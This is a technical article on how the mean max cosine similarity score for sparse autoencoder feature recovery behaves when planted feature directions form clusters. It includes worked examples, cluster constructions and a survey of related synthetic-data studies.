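# Mean max cosine similarity and recovery scores when planted feature directions cluster

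## Planted features, learned dictionaries and the mean max cosine similarity

Mean max cosine similarity (MMCS) is a score for evaluating methods that look for features inside neural networks. Researchers generate artificial data from a set of directions they have chosen, run the method on that data, and measure how closely the directions it finds align with the chosen ones. MMCS is mainly used to test sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for interpreting language models. The score is easy to understand when the chosen directions point in clearly different ways, but harder when several of them lie close together.

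### Activations as sparse sums

A neural network turns each input into lists of numbers called activations. A list with d entries is a vector, an arrow in d-dimensional space. Much interpretability research assumes that this arrow is a sum of simpler arrows, each standing for one property of the input, such as legal language or a DNA sequence. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write the assumption as an equation, which in slightly different letters reads:

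x = a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2 + … + a_N v_N

Here x is the activation vector, v_i is the fixed direction of feature i, and the coefficient a_i is the strength of that feature on a given input. The coefficients are never negative, and they are sparse, meaning that nearly all of them are zero on any one input.

N can be larger than d, which researchers call superposition. A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, so some of the feature directions must then overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is active, projecting x onto the three directions gives the right strength for that feature and negative numbers for the other two, so setting negative numbers to zero gives the correct value for all three. If all three are active at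 equal strength, the vectors cancel and x is zero, as if no feature were present, but sparsity makes such collisions rare.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network with one hidden layer that is meant to recover the terms of the sum from x. The encoder multiplies x by a matrix, adds a bias and sets negative results to zero (the ReLU function), which leaves L non-negative numbers z_1 to z_L. The decoder rebuilds x as a weighted sum of L learned directions w_1 to w_L, with the z_j as weights. People call these learned directions latents, and the whole set a dictionary. In the classic design, training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty λ times the sum of the z_j. This L1 penalty pushes the network to rebuild each x from few latents. The hope is that the network will minimise this loss by learning the v_i themselves. The v_i do not appear in the training objective, so only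 experiments can show whether the network learns them.

### Why researchers plant features

Nobody knows the true feature directions in a real language model, but synthetic data can be built from known ones. The experimenter fixes N unit vectors in d dimensions (the planted features), draws sparse coefficients at random, and trains an SAE on the weighted sums of the vectors. *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) starts with synthetic data because learned and input features can be compared directly only when the input features are known, which they usually aren't for real data.

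Good reconstruction doesn't show that an SAE has found the planted features, even when only a few latents are allowed per input. Korznikov and colleagues tested this with 3,200 planted features in 100 dimensions and an SAE of matching size. When all features were equally frequent, three of the four SAE designs explained about two thirds of the variance but found almost none of the features. For one of these, BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 planted features had a latent with a cosine above 0.8. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of them.

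Synthetic tests are also limited in what they establish. Shi and colleagues point out that such a test shows recovery only for the chosen data generator, and that applying the result to a trained network requires checking whether the network's features behave like the planted ones. The arrangement of the planted directions is one of the experimenter's choices.

### The score

The cosine similarity of two vectors is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. For unit vectors it is just the inner product. MMCS takes each planted feature, finds its highest cosine with any learned direction, and averages those highest values:

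MMCS = (1/N) Σ_i max_j cos(v_i, w_j)

The three arrows in the plane serve to show how it behaves. Let the planted features v_1, v_2 and v_3 point at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and suppose an SAE with four latents has learned directions at 250, 0, 60 and 100 degrees. The cosines are then:

| | w_1 (250°) | w_2 (0°) | w_3 (60°) | w_4 (100°) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v_1 (0°) | −0.34 | 1.00 | 0.50 | −0.17 |
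| v_2 (120°) | −0.64 | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| v_3 (240°) | 0.98 | −0.50 | −1.00 | −0.77 |

The highest value in each row is 1.00, 0.94 and 0.98, so the MMCS is 0.97.

The latents came out in a different order from the planted features, but this doesn't affect the score, because the maximum is taken over the whole row. Order shouldn't matter, since the experimenter's numbering of the features is arbitrary and the SAE is not given it. The score also ignores w_3, which matches nothing well, so deleting it leaves the MMCS at 0.97. Adding a hundred more latents in random directions cannot lower the MMCS, because adding items to a list never lowers its maximum. Researchers can therefore score dictionaries that are larger than the planted set, which they usually want to do because they don't know how many features to expect in real data. However, the MMCS does not penalize a dictionary for latents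 that correspond to no feature.

### Running the maximum the other way

A researcher can also take the maximum down each column of the table, which measures how close each latent is to its nearest planted feature. These maxima are 0.98, 1.00, 0.50 and 0.94, with a mean of 0.86, and the 0.50 shows that w_3 is not close to any planted feature. Taking the maximum from planted to learned tests whether the method found each feature, while taking it from learned to planted tests whether each latent matches a feature. A dictionary with ten perfect latents for a thousand planted features would do very well on the second test and badly on the first. Below, MMCS always means planted to learned.

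Neither version penalizes duplicate latents. Replacing w_3 with a second copy of w_2 leaves the planted-to-learned mean at 0.97 and raises the learned-to-planted mean to 0.98, although the four latents still cover only three features. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a synthetic-data benchmark, addresses this by finding each latent's best-matching planted feature and measuring the fraction of latents that track unique features. Another remedy is to pair latents and features one-to-one before averaging, as the benchmark's mean correlation coefficient does.

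Papers also differ in how they treat negative cosines. Korznikov and colleagues use the signed cosine, as in the table. *SynthSAEBench* takes absolute values, so an arrow and its opposite count as the same direction. In the small example, w_3 is exactly opposite to v_3, so taking absolute values makes it a perfect match and raises the MMCS to 0.98. The case for absolute values is strongest when coefficients can take either sign, because a feature with coefficient 2 and its mirror image with coefficient −2 contribute the same to the sum. In an SAE with a ReLU, coefficients cannot be negative, so a latent that points away from a feature is no use for representing it. The signed version seems better there, though the two versions will rarely differ by much when the planted features have positive cosines to one another.

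### The 2022 report

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge introduced MMCS to interpretability research in a 2022 interim report at Conjecture, an AI safety company. They tested whether a very simple method could take features out of superposition. They drew 512 planted features uniformly at random from a sphere in 256 dimensions. To make the data a little more like a real network's, they made some features occur more often than others and certain features tend to be active together. Then they trained SAEs with an L1 penalty and computed the MMCS.

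The simple method worked, which the authors say slightly surprised them. They had thought an autoencoder might well find directions that reconstruct the data accurately but have little to do with the planted ones. With a dictionary of 512 latents, recovery was good for L1 coefficients from about 0.03 to 0.3. Below that range, reconstruction could still be good while recovery was poor, and far above it, the latents stopped activating. With the coefficient fixed at 0.1, dictionaries one to eight times the size of the planted set recovered the features almost completely, and the MMCS fell only slowly as the dictionaries grew.

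Larger dictionaries also seemed to need a larger penalty, partly because the authors had divided the L1 term by the number of latents, which shrank the effective penalty as the dictionary grew. One of them later called this choice silly in a comment under the report. The range from 0.03 to 0.3 depends on that convention and needs checking before it is used in a different set-up.

*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a similar setup, planting 100 random unit vectors in 50 dimensions, the same ratio of two features per dimension. Korznikov and colleagues consider a ratio of about two too easy and used 32. When they also made some features much rarer than others, three of their four SAE designs recovered 7 to 9% of the features and TopK recovered 43%, nearly all of them among the most frequent. So the 2022 result shows that an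 SAE can recover planted features under fairly easy conditions, but it doesn't guarantee recovery in general.

The Conjecture report notes that MMCS considers only the single most similar latent for each planted feature, so it doesn't account for redundant copies. The team expected to need a better metric, especially if they went on to vary how strongly features correlate. Some readers pointed out in the comments that a middling MMCS is ambiguous, because the dictionary may represent every feature moderately well or may have some features and lack the rest. An MMCS of 0.6, for instance, could come from every feature scoring 0.6, or from half scoring 1.0 and the other half 0.2. The readers asked for a histogram of the individual values, and the author who replied agreed that it would be interesting to see.

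"Correlation" can mean two things here. The report uses it to mean that two features tend to be active on the same inputs, but it can also mean that their directions are similar, so that v_1 and v_2 have a high cosine. In reply to a commenter's question, the author said that features in language models almost certainly do co-occur, but that correlated directions make little sense for a real model, since a network learns its directions and does not sample them from a distribution. The point about sampling is fair, but it does not settle how close together the learned directions end up, which matters for a score computed from cosines.

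In the 2022 data, planted features were rarely close to each other. Two random directions in 256 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.06 in size, and by a rough calculation, a feature's cosine with the nearest of the 511 others is only about 0.2. A latent that has a cosine of 0.95 with one planted feature in such data cannot also be close to another, so a high best cosine is very good evidence that the SAE has found that particular feature.

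### An older distance, and planted features that crowd together

Researchers averaged best matches before the measure was named mean max cosine similarity (MMCS). Signal processing had long studied dictionary learning, the problem of finding a set of directions, called atoms, whose sparse sums can rebuild the data. In *Learned Greedy Method (LGM)*, Khatib, Simon and Elad (2020) find the learned atom nearest to each true atom, compute one minus the absolute cosine between the two, and average over the true atoms. The result is one minus the MMCS with absolute cosines. They used it to compare two kinds of network for sparse coding, and reported that the dictionaries learned by their own method almost converged to the true one, while those learned by the other, LISTA, remained far from it.

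Khatib and colleagues used a true dictionary of 400 atoms in 100 dimensions. Each atom was a sampled cosine wave of a different frequency, and waves of neighbouring frequencies are very similar. If the frequencies are evenly spaced in the usual way, two neighbouring atoms have a cosine similarity of roughly 0.9. A learned dictionary containing only every second atom would then miss half of the true atoms, yet its average distance from the true dictionary would be only about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. We could therefore hardly tell from this distance alone whether their method left any atoms out.

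MMCS can also be misleadingly high when planted features come in tight groups. Suppose ten planted features each have a cosine of 0.8 to each of the others, and a dictionary has learned exactly one of them. The other nine already have a best cosine of at least 0.8, even though the SAE has learned nothing that would distinguish them. A high best cosine therefore doesn't show that the SAE has learned a particular feature when several planted features point in similar directions.

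## How clustered directions are planted, and what existing test data use

One way to plant such a group is to give every feature in it a shared part and a private part:

v_i = √ρ · μ + √(1−ρ) · u_i

Here μ is a unit vector shared by the whole group, and u_i is a unit vector specific to feature i. The u_i are perpendicular to μ and to one another. Each planted feature v_i is a unit vector because its squared length is ρ + (1−ρ) = 1. Any two different features in the group have cosine similarity √ρ · √ρ = ρ, because only their shared parts contribute to the inner product. We call such a group a cluster and its members siblings.

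The running example has clusters of k = 10 features with ρ = 0.8, so each feature is 0.894 μ + 0.447 u_i. Two features in the same cluster are about 37 degrees apart, and each is about 27 degrees from μ, which is not a planted feature.

Ten siblings span ten dimensions, so if different clusters are perpendicular to each other, there can be no more planted features than dimensions, and there is no superposition. To get superposition, the experimenter has to let the clusters overlap. The simplest way is to draw every μ and u_i at random, which makes the cosine between siblings only approximately ρ. When ρ is 0.8, the cosine typically differs from it by less than 0.01 in 768 dimensions, but by much more in eight or ten dimensions.

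Another way to plant clustered directions is to draw vectors from a Gaussian distribution that is stretched along some axes and rescale them to unit length, so that they concentrate around the long axes. Korznikov and colleagues do this with the covariance of real language-model activations, though they use it to initialise learned directions, not to plant features. The result looks more like a real model, but it has no single ρ because the cosine varies from pair to pair. If the Gaussian is centred on zero, about half the vectors point towards each end of a given axis, so each cluster has a mirror image on the opposite side.

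A third recipe builds child directions by adding a different offset to a parent direction for each child. This is the cluster formula with μ as the parent, except that the parent is also a planted feature. With ρ = 0.8, the parent has cosine 0.894 with each child, so it is closer to the children than they are to each other. Real hierarchies may not look like this. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that parent and child concepts in neural networks tend to be perpendicular, while concepts on the same level overlap.

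### Pointing alike and firing together

An experimenter can set correlation in direction and correlation in firing independently. For example, two features can have perpendicular directions, with cosine 0, and still fire on exactly the same inputs. A toy model in *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) comes close to this case. It has 50 features in 40 dimensions, with directions that overlap only slightly. Feature 0 tends to fire with features 1 to 4 in one version and tends not to in another.

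The experimenter can just as easily build the reverse, a cluster whose siblings point in similar directions but never fire together, by setting ρ = 0.8 and allowing at most one sibling to fire on any input.

The firing rule changes how much of the activation lies along the shared direction μ. If only one sibling fires, with strength 1, then 80% of the activation's squared length lies along μ and 20% along that sibling's private direction. If all ten fire with strength 1, the shared parts add up to 80 units of squared length and the private parts to only 2, so about 98% lies along μ. In the second case, telling the siblings apart does little to reduce an SAE's reconstruction error. An experiment on clusters should therefore report how the siblings fire as well as their cosine.

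In trained networks, features that fire together may well also have similar directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) trained small networks on six features in three pairs, where the features in each pair tended to fire together. When firing was very sparse, the network arranged the six directions in a regular hexagon with the members of each pair side by side, giving them a cosine of 0.5. Each direction had the same cosine with its other neighbour, which was not its co-firing partner, so the pairs can't be identified from the directions alone. As firing became less sparse, each pair a and b gradually collapsed into the single direction (a+b)/√2.

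Learned directions can also be more alike than the planted ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs on their toy model, varying how many latents could fire per input, and measured the cosines between the learned directions. The cosines were lowest when the allowed number was close to the true number of active features. An SAE with the wrong setting can therefore learn similar directions even when the planted features barely overlap.

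### Measures of crowding

Coherence, a standard measure in signal processing, is the largest absolute cosine between any two directions in a dictionary. *Compressed Sensing with Coherent and Redundant Dictionaries* (2010) explains why it matters using the extreme case of two identical directions. Nobody can tell from the data which of them was active, or in what mixture, but the signal itself may still be recoverable because all the possible mixtures add up to the same vector. Siblings at cosine 0.8 are a milder case. They can be distinguished in principle, but the difference between them has length 0.63, compared with 1.41 for two perpendicular features, so it takes less noise to hide it.

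Coherence depends on the single closest pair, while nearest-neighbour similarity averages each planted feature's highest absolute cosine with any other planted feature. *SynthSAEBench* writes this average as ρ_mm and uses it to describe the degree of superposition in its data.

A few tight clusters may barely change the average nearest-neighbour similarity. Suppose the average is 0.15 across 16,384 planted features, and we replace a hundred of them with ten clusters from the running example. The average rises to about 0.154. A reported average of 0.15 therefore doesn't rule out a hundred features that each have a nearest neighbour at similarity 0.8.

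Neither measure shows how large the clusters are. Costa and colleagues use the Babel function, which also comes from signal processing. For a chosen number r, it is the largest sum of absolute cosines between any one direction in the dictionary and r others. The table compares three ways of arranging 1,000 planted features in 1,000 dimensions, with all unrelated features perpendicular. The values follow from the definitions.

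| Arrangement | Coherence | Nearest-neighbour similarity | Babel function, r = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cluster of ten at 0.8, the rest perpendicular | 0.8 | 0.008 | 7.2 |
| 500 pairs at 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 100 clusters of ten at 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 7.2 |

Coherence is the same in all three cases. Nearest-neighbour similarity distinguishes the case with a single cluster, and the Babel function distinguishes the pairs, but no column separates all three. A histogram of the features' nearest-neighbour cosines, together with the cluster sizes, would be more informative than any of these numbers.

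### What existing generators plant

Most synthetic tests of SAEs draw their planted directions uniformly from a sphere, including those in the 2022 Conjecture report and those by Korznikov and colleagues. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) draws features from a spherical Gaussian, which has no preferred axis, so their directions are also uniform.

How close uniform directions come to each other depends on the number of features and the dimension. *SynthSAEBench* includes a formula for this, based on the exact distribution of the cosine between two random directions. The first three values below are calculated the same way, and the last comes from the benchmark itself.

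| Test data | Planted features | Dimensions | Nearest-neighbour similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjecture report | 512 | 256 | 0.20 |
| Chen and colleagues | 4,096 | 128 | 0.33 |
| Korznikov and colleagues | 3,200 | 100 | 0.36 |
| *SynthSAEBench* | 16,384 | 768 | 0.15 |

All of these are far below 0.8, and so are the cosines of even the closest pairs. The closest pair among the 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions should have a cosine of only about 0.5, and the closest among 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions about 0.2. Adding more features barely increases the overlap, which grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. *SynthSAEBench* gives an approximation, √(ln N / d), that shows this trend well but comes to 0.11 for the benchmark's own settings, so the exact formula is better for actual values.

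*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* adds one constant vector to every activation, whichever features are active. This gives the data a shared direction without giving the features one, and the planted features cluster no more than they would by chance. In the cluster model, the shared direction μ appears only when a member of the cluster fires.

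*SynthSAEBench* is the largest and most detailed of these generators. To decide which features fire on an input, it draws one number per feature from a joint Gaussian distribution and switches a feature on if its number exceeds a threshold. It sets the thresholds so that each feature fires at a chosen rate, between 0.05% and 40% of inputs. Correlations between the Gaussian numbers make some features fire together. At the standard settings these correlations are small, typically around 0.05 in magnitude by direct calculation.

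A hierarchy adds much stronger dependence between features. It consists of 128 trees, each with a root and three levels below it, with four children per parent. That makes 85 features per tree and 10,880 in all. A child can fire only when its parent does, only one child of each parent can fire at a time, and a child's strength scales with its parent's. About 34 features are active on a typical input.

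None of this affects the directions, which the benchmark draws at random and then pushes apart with 100 steps of gradient descent on the sum of their squared cosines. This probably changes the typical overlap very little, since random directions in 768 dimensions would already have a nearest-neighbour similarity of about 0.15. If one feature stands for "dog" and its child for "golden retriever", the child's direction is no closer to its parent's than to an unrelated feature's. *SynthSAEBench* states in its limitations that it does not attempt to model complex feature geometry beyond superposition noise. So a good score on it is evidence that an SAE handles co-firing, but not that it can separate features with similar directions.

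The sampled cosine waves of Khatib and colleagues are an exception, but these atoms form a chain rather than separate groups. Each atom is close to a few neighbours and nearly perpendicular to most others.

### Clusters in dictionaries learned from language models

Uniform directions would be a reasonable choice for test data if real features never clustered. There is good evidence that the directions SAEs learn from language models do cluster, but it is less clear what this implies about the features themselves.

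The best-known sign is feature splitting, which *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders (2025)* defines as one direction breaking up into several as the dictionary grows. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example from the language model Mistral-7B. They selected 77 SAE latents by their responses to month names. The activations for the twelve months form a ring, and individual latents capture only slices of it.

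Dalili and Mahdavi explain this by a mismatch between a feature that fills a plane and an SAE that represents features by single directions. If the SAE can use only one latent per input and must reconstruct every point on a ring to within a tenth of the radius, each point must lie within about 5.7 degrees of the direction that covers it. The SAE therefore needs 32 directions around the ring, and each has a cosine similarity of about 0.98 with its neighbours. Halving the permitted error roughly doubles the number of directions. With two latents per input, two perpendicular directions are enough in their setting, which allows negative coefficients.

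Even then, an L1 penalty favours extra directions. Rebuilding a point of length 1 that lies halfway between two perpendicular directions takes coefficients that sum to 1.41 if only those two are used. A latent pointing straight at it needs a coefficient of 1, so its penalty is smaller. Dalili and Mahdavi prove a general version of this for points spread evenly over a sphere, with the coefficients chosen optimally for each input. Their proof does not cover SAEs that limit the number of active latents directly. They also report clusters of redundant directions in published SAEs for GPT-2 and Mistral-7B.

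*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels and colleagues, 2024) uses such clusters to search for multi-dimensional features. It groups the learned directions by pairwise cosine, removes the contribution of every latent outside a group, and checks whether the remaining reconstructions need more than one dimension. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) looks at learned directions on a larger scale and finds that groups of features that fire together are also far closer together in space than they would be if the geometry were random. It also finds that the directions are spread unevenly, most of all in the middle layers. So co-firing and similar direction seem to go together in real dictionaries, while *SynthSAEBench* has only the co-firing.

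These studies measure only learned directions. A cluster of latents could mean that the model has many similar features, that the SAE has split one multidimensional feature into several latents, or that the SAE has mixed features that fire together. Only the first case matches the cluster model exactly. The evidence is strong enough to justify building clustered test data, but I would not use it to estimate ρ or k for real features.

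### Experiments that vary the clustering

The closest match to the cluster model is an appendix experiment in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (Xiao and Wilson, 2026). The paper mainly studies how a network's readout, the linear map from its last hidden activations to its output scores, affects SAE training. As an additional check, Xiao and Wilson planted 16 features in eight dimensions by mixing a shared direction with random private ones, using the same weights √ρ and √(1−ρ). They set ρ to 0 or 0.7, let one, two or four features fire at a time, and trained SAEs with 16 latents. Combining these settings with two readouts, four ways of scaling the inputs, two learning rates and three random seeds gave 288 training runs.

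Xiao and Wilson score recovery by pairing learned and planted directions one-to-one and averaging the signed cosines. They compare their scaling methods at a given ρ, but decline to compare scores between ρ = 0 and ρ = 0.7, because when planted features are very similar, one learned direction can resemble several of them, which makes the score hard to interpret. In a further experiment with ρ values of 0, 0.35 and 0.7, they instead score whether latents fire on the right inputs.

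This set-up could have revealed little about separate clusters in any case, because all 16 features share one direction and so form a single cluster. Their 16 private parts also can't all be perpendicular in eight dimensions, and Xiao and Wilson note that ρ is a setting of the construction, not a measured cosine. Even at ρ = 0 the features are crowded, because the average cosine between each of 16 random directions in eight dimensions and its nearest neighbour is about 0.6.

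Costa and colleagues varied similarity more systematically but used a different score. They planted 20 concepts in a two-level tree with 11 parents, three of which had three children each. Concepts on different levels were perpendicular, and the cosine between concepts on the same level ranged from 0 to 0.9. They compared the pattern of cosines among the learned directions with the planted pattern, separately within and across levels, and took the median over ten runs.

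At low similarity, a standard ReLU SAE and a BatchTopK SAE kept the similarities within each level but let child directions drift towards their parents. A Matryoshka SAE, which trains nested parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the input on their own, kept the levels apart but gave siblings negative cosines that were not in the planted data. MP-SAE, the paper's own design, picks latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before picking the next. At low to moderate similarity, it preserved both the similarities within levels and the separation between them. At high similarity it did worse on both, and eventually it kept the levels apart but no longer preserved the similarities within them. Crowding can therefore change which SAE design looks best, at least in a toy model with 20 features.

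Costa and colleagues do not report how MMCS or the recovery rate changes with similarity. A short search of preprints, but not blogs or forums, found no experiment that plants many separate clusters, varies ρ, and reports either score.

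## Inflated matches to neighbouring features

Much of what such an experiment would show follows from the cluster formula alone. The scores below are calculated from the definitions, not measured, assuming that different clusters are perpendicular to one another.

### Credit for the shared part

Because each planted feature v_i in a cluster has a shared part and a private part, its cosine with any learned direction w has two terms:

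cos(v_i, w) = √ρ (μ · w) + √(1−ρ) (u_i · w)

The first term is the same for every feature in the cluster because it depends only on how well w lines up with the shared direction. Only the second term differs between features. In the running example, a latent that points exactly along μ has no component along any feature's private part, but it still has a cosine of 0.894 with each of the ten features.

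Now suppose that the SAE has learned one member of the cluster exactly, so that w = v_1. Its cosine is 1 with v_1 and ρ with each of the k−1 siblings. The average over the cluster, which we call x, is:

x = (1 + (k−1)ρ) / k = ρ + (1−ρ)/k

This is the MMCS of the single-member dictionary, which holds one exact member of each cluster and nothing else. In the running example it is 0.82. The feature the SAE learned contributes 0.10 and the nine it missed contribute 0.72, so nearly nine tenths of the score comes from features that are not in the dictionary. Learning each additional sibling exactly would add only 0.02.

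The mean-direction dictionary holds the normalised average of each cluster. To find its score, let s be the sum v_1 + … + v_k. The inner product of any v_i with s is 1 from the feature itself plus ρ from each sibling, which comes to kx. Adding up k of these products gives the squared length of s, k²x, so its length is k√x. The cosine is the inner product divided by that length:

cos(v_i, s/|s|) = kx / (k√x) = √x

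In the running example this is √0.82, or about 0.906, for all ten features. It is slightly more than the 0.894 for μ because the average direction keeps a little of each feature's private part. No other single direction has a higher average cosine with the cluster, since the average cosine is the inner product of w with s/k, which is largest when w points along s.

The mean direction does not isolate any of the ten features, because each has the same inner product with the latent, 0.906, when it fires alone with strength 1.

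### A better dictionary with a lower score

When the siblings differ, x is less than 1, so √x is larger than x. An SAE that blends a whole cluster into one latent therefore scores higher than one that uses the latent for a single correct feature. The gap is largest at x = 0.25, where it is 0.25.

The noisy complete dictionary also has a lower MMCS than the mean-direction dictionary, 0.90 against 0.906, despite having ten times as many latents. It has a separate latent for every planted feature, each at cosine 0.90 to its own feature. If the errors are perpendicular to the cluster, each latent has a cosine of only 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 with the sibling features, so every planted feature's best match is its own latent, and the MMCS is 0.90. A dictionary whose latents exactly match five of every ten planted features also scores 0.90.

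The margin is small, and a complete dictionary with cosines of 0.91 would score higher. But the ranking depends on how noisy the latents are, even though the more important difference is that only one dictionary separates the ten features. In tighter clusters, the complete dictionary has to be even more accurate. With ten siblings at ρ = 0.95, each latent must lie within about 12 degrees of its feature to score higher than the blend.

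| Cluster size and dictionary | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 2, mean direction (√x) | 0.707 | 0.806 | 0.866 | 0.949 | 0.987 |
| k = 2, single member (x) | 0.500 | 0.650 | 0.750 | 0.900 | 0.975 |
| k = 10, mean direction (√x) | 0.316 | 0.608 | 0.742 | 0.906 | 0.977 |
| k = 10, single member (x) | 0.100 | 0.370 | 0.550 | 0.820 | 0.955 |
| k = 100, mean direction (√x) | 0.100 | 0.554 | 0.711 | 0.896 | 0.975 |
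| k = 100, single member (x) | 0.010 | 0.307 | 0.505 | 0.802 | 0.951 |

As clusters get larger, the term (1−ρ)/k vanishes, so the single-member score approaches ρ and the mean-direction score approaches √ρ, the cosine between a feature and μ. At ρ = 0.8, going from ten siblings to a hundred lowers both scores by less than 0.02, even though each dictionary now has one latent for a hundred features. The MMCS can therefore stay high even when a tight cluster is very large.

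As ρ approaches 1, both scores approach 1. This is a minor fault, because the siblings are then almost the same direction. The scores are most misleading at intermediate values such as 0.8, where the siblings are still 37 degrees apart.

At ρ = 0 the features are perpendicular, and the single-member score is 1/k, the fraction of features the SAE has learned. The mean direction still scores 1/√k. For two features, it is the diagonal between them, which has a cosine of 0.707 with each. So MMCS somewhat favours blends even when features don't cluster, and clustering makes this much worse.

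### Running the maximum from learned to planted

Comparing each latent with its nearest planted feature does not expose a blend either, because the mean direction's cosine with its nearest feature is again √x.

| Dictionary | Latents per cluster | Features isolated, of ten | MMCS (planted to learned) | Learned to planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-member | 1 | 1 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Mean-direction | 1 | 0 | 0.906 | 0.906 |
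| Noisy complete | 10 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The single-member dictionary gets a perfect score, as expected, because this direction of comparison ignores missed features. The bigger problem is that the mean-direction dictionary scores higher than the noisy complete dictionary in both directions, so no weighted average of the two scores can put the noisy complete dictionary first.

A mean direction is also equally close to all ten planted features in its cluster. In practice, rounding error or slight irregularities in the data will determine which one is the best match, so a researcher who labels the latent "feature 7" has learned nothing that distinguishes feature 7 from the other nine. The uniqueness measure in *SynthSAEBench* doesn't detect this problem. It divides the number of different best-matching features by the number of latents, and since each mean direction matches a feature in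 a different cluster, the dictionary gets a perfect 1.

### Averages over mixed data

The fault is harder to see when only some of the features cluster. Suppose 900 of 1,000 planted features are perpendicular to all the others, while the remaining 100 form ten clusters like those in the running example. An SAE learns the 900 isolated features perfectly and one mean direction for each cluster. Its MMCS is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.906, or 0.991.

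The dictionary doesn't distinguish any of the 100 clustered features from its siblings, yet most readers would take its MMCS of 0.991 for almost perfect recovery. If the SAE had learned every clustered feature and missed 100 isolated ones, the MMCS would have been 0.90. Missing 100 features therefore lowers the score by 0.10 if they are isolated but by only 0.009 if they are clustered, and the smaller drop is easy to mistake for ordinary training error. A dictionary with a separate latent for each of the 1,000 features, all at cosine similarity 0.99 to their features, would score 0.990, slightly below the dictionary that merges the cluster.

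Reporting the average best cosine for each cluster separately avoids this dilution. In the example, the averages are 1.00 for the isolated features and 0.906 for each cluster. When the data have no clear clusters, the experimenter can plot each planted feature's best cosine against its highest cosine with another planted feature. A feature on the diagonal has matched no better than it would have if the SAE had learned only its nearest neighbour. With the single-member dictionary, nine of every ten features lie exactly on the diagonal. How far above the diagonal a feature should be depends partly on the correction for chance and partly on the choice of threshold.

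Neither report distinguishes the mean-direction dictionary from the noisy complete one, because all ten siblings have a best cosine of about 0.90 in both dictionaries. To tell them apart, the experimenter also has to record which latent supplied each match. A single latent supplies all ten matches in the mean-direction dictionary, while the noisy complete dictionary has a different latent for each sibling.

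### Why reconstruction can favour a blend

The example dictionaries are constructed, and an SAE might never learn anything like them. But there is good reason to expect blends when latents are scarce. Suppose one sibling fires at a time, with strength 1, and the SAE has a single latent for the cluster. The best reconstruction along that latent leaves a squared error of 1 minus the squared cosine between the latent and the sibling that fired. If the latent is the mean direction, this error is 1 − 0.82 = 0.18 on every input. If it matches a single sibling, the error is zero when that sibling fires and 0.36 otherwise, averaging 0.324. Training on reconstruction error therefore favours the blend.

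More latents reduce the error, but slowly. If each input may use one latent, r well-chosen latents leave a total error of (1−ρ)(k−r), summed over the k features. In the running example, each extra latent reduces the error by 0.2, while a latent for an isolated feature of the same frequency reduces it by 1. An SAE with too few latents therefore has the lowest error when it covers every isolated feature before splitting any cluster. In the example with 1,000 features, the 910-latent dictionary with the lowest possible error is the one that scored 0.991.

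Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, prove a related result for models that map images and text into one shared space, where a concept can have one direction for images and another for text. In one example, an image latent and a text latent for baseball have a cosine of 0.58. The proof assumes very sparse features and an SAE that uses one latent per input. With enough latents, giving every direction its own latent minimises the reconstruction loss to leading order. With fewer, some distinct directions share a latent. By the formula above, an even blend of the two baseball directions would have a cosine of 0.89 with each.

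This result is closer to the cluster case than most of the evidence, because the image and text directions never occur in the same input, so the collapse can't be due to their firing together. However, the result applies to the minimum of the loss, which training may not reach.

A shortage of latents is probably normal in practice. *SynthSAEBench* recommends SAEs with 4,096 latents for its 16,384 planted features, on the grounds that SAEs for language models always have fewer latents than there are true features.

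### Blends in toy experiments

In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained SAEs with a single latent on two perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. When the features fired independently, the latent learned the more frequent one correctly. When the second feature could fire only alongside the first, and did so 20% of the time, the latent mixed the two, which they call hedging. Its cosine similarity with the second feature was about a quarter of that with the first.

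The ratio implies cosines of about 0.97 and 0.24, which give an MMCS of about 0.61. A latent that had learned the first feature exactly would have scored 0.50, so the blend again scores higher.

A stronger sparsity penalty didn't remove the mixing in that case, but it did when the features were only loosely correlated and could also fire separately. The latent was then a blend with an L1 coefficient of 0.001 and correct with 0.1. When the features tended not to fire together, the latent took on a negative component of the second feature. SAEs with two latents recovered both features perfectly under positive and negative correlation, which suggests that the mixing came from having too few latents.

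Chanin and colleagues also looked for hedging in SAEs trained on the language model Gemma-2-2b. They added 64 latents to a trained SAE, continued training, and measured how far the old latents had moved along the new ones, compared with random directions. The effect was much stronger in narrow SAEs but still present at 65,536 latents, the widest they tried. This suggests that hedging isn't confined to toy models, though nobody can measure how far each latent was from the true feature direction when the features are unknown.

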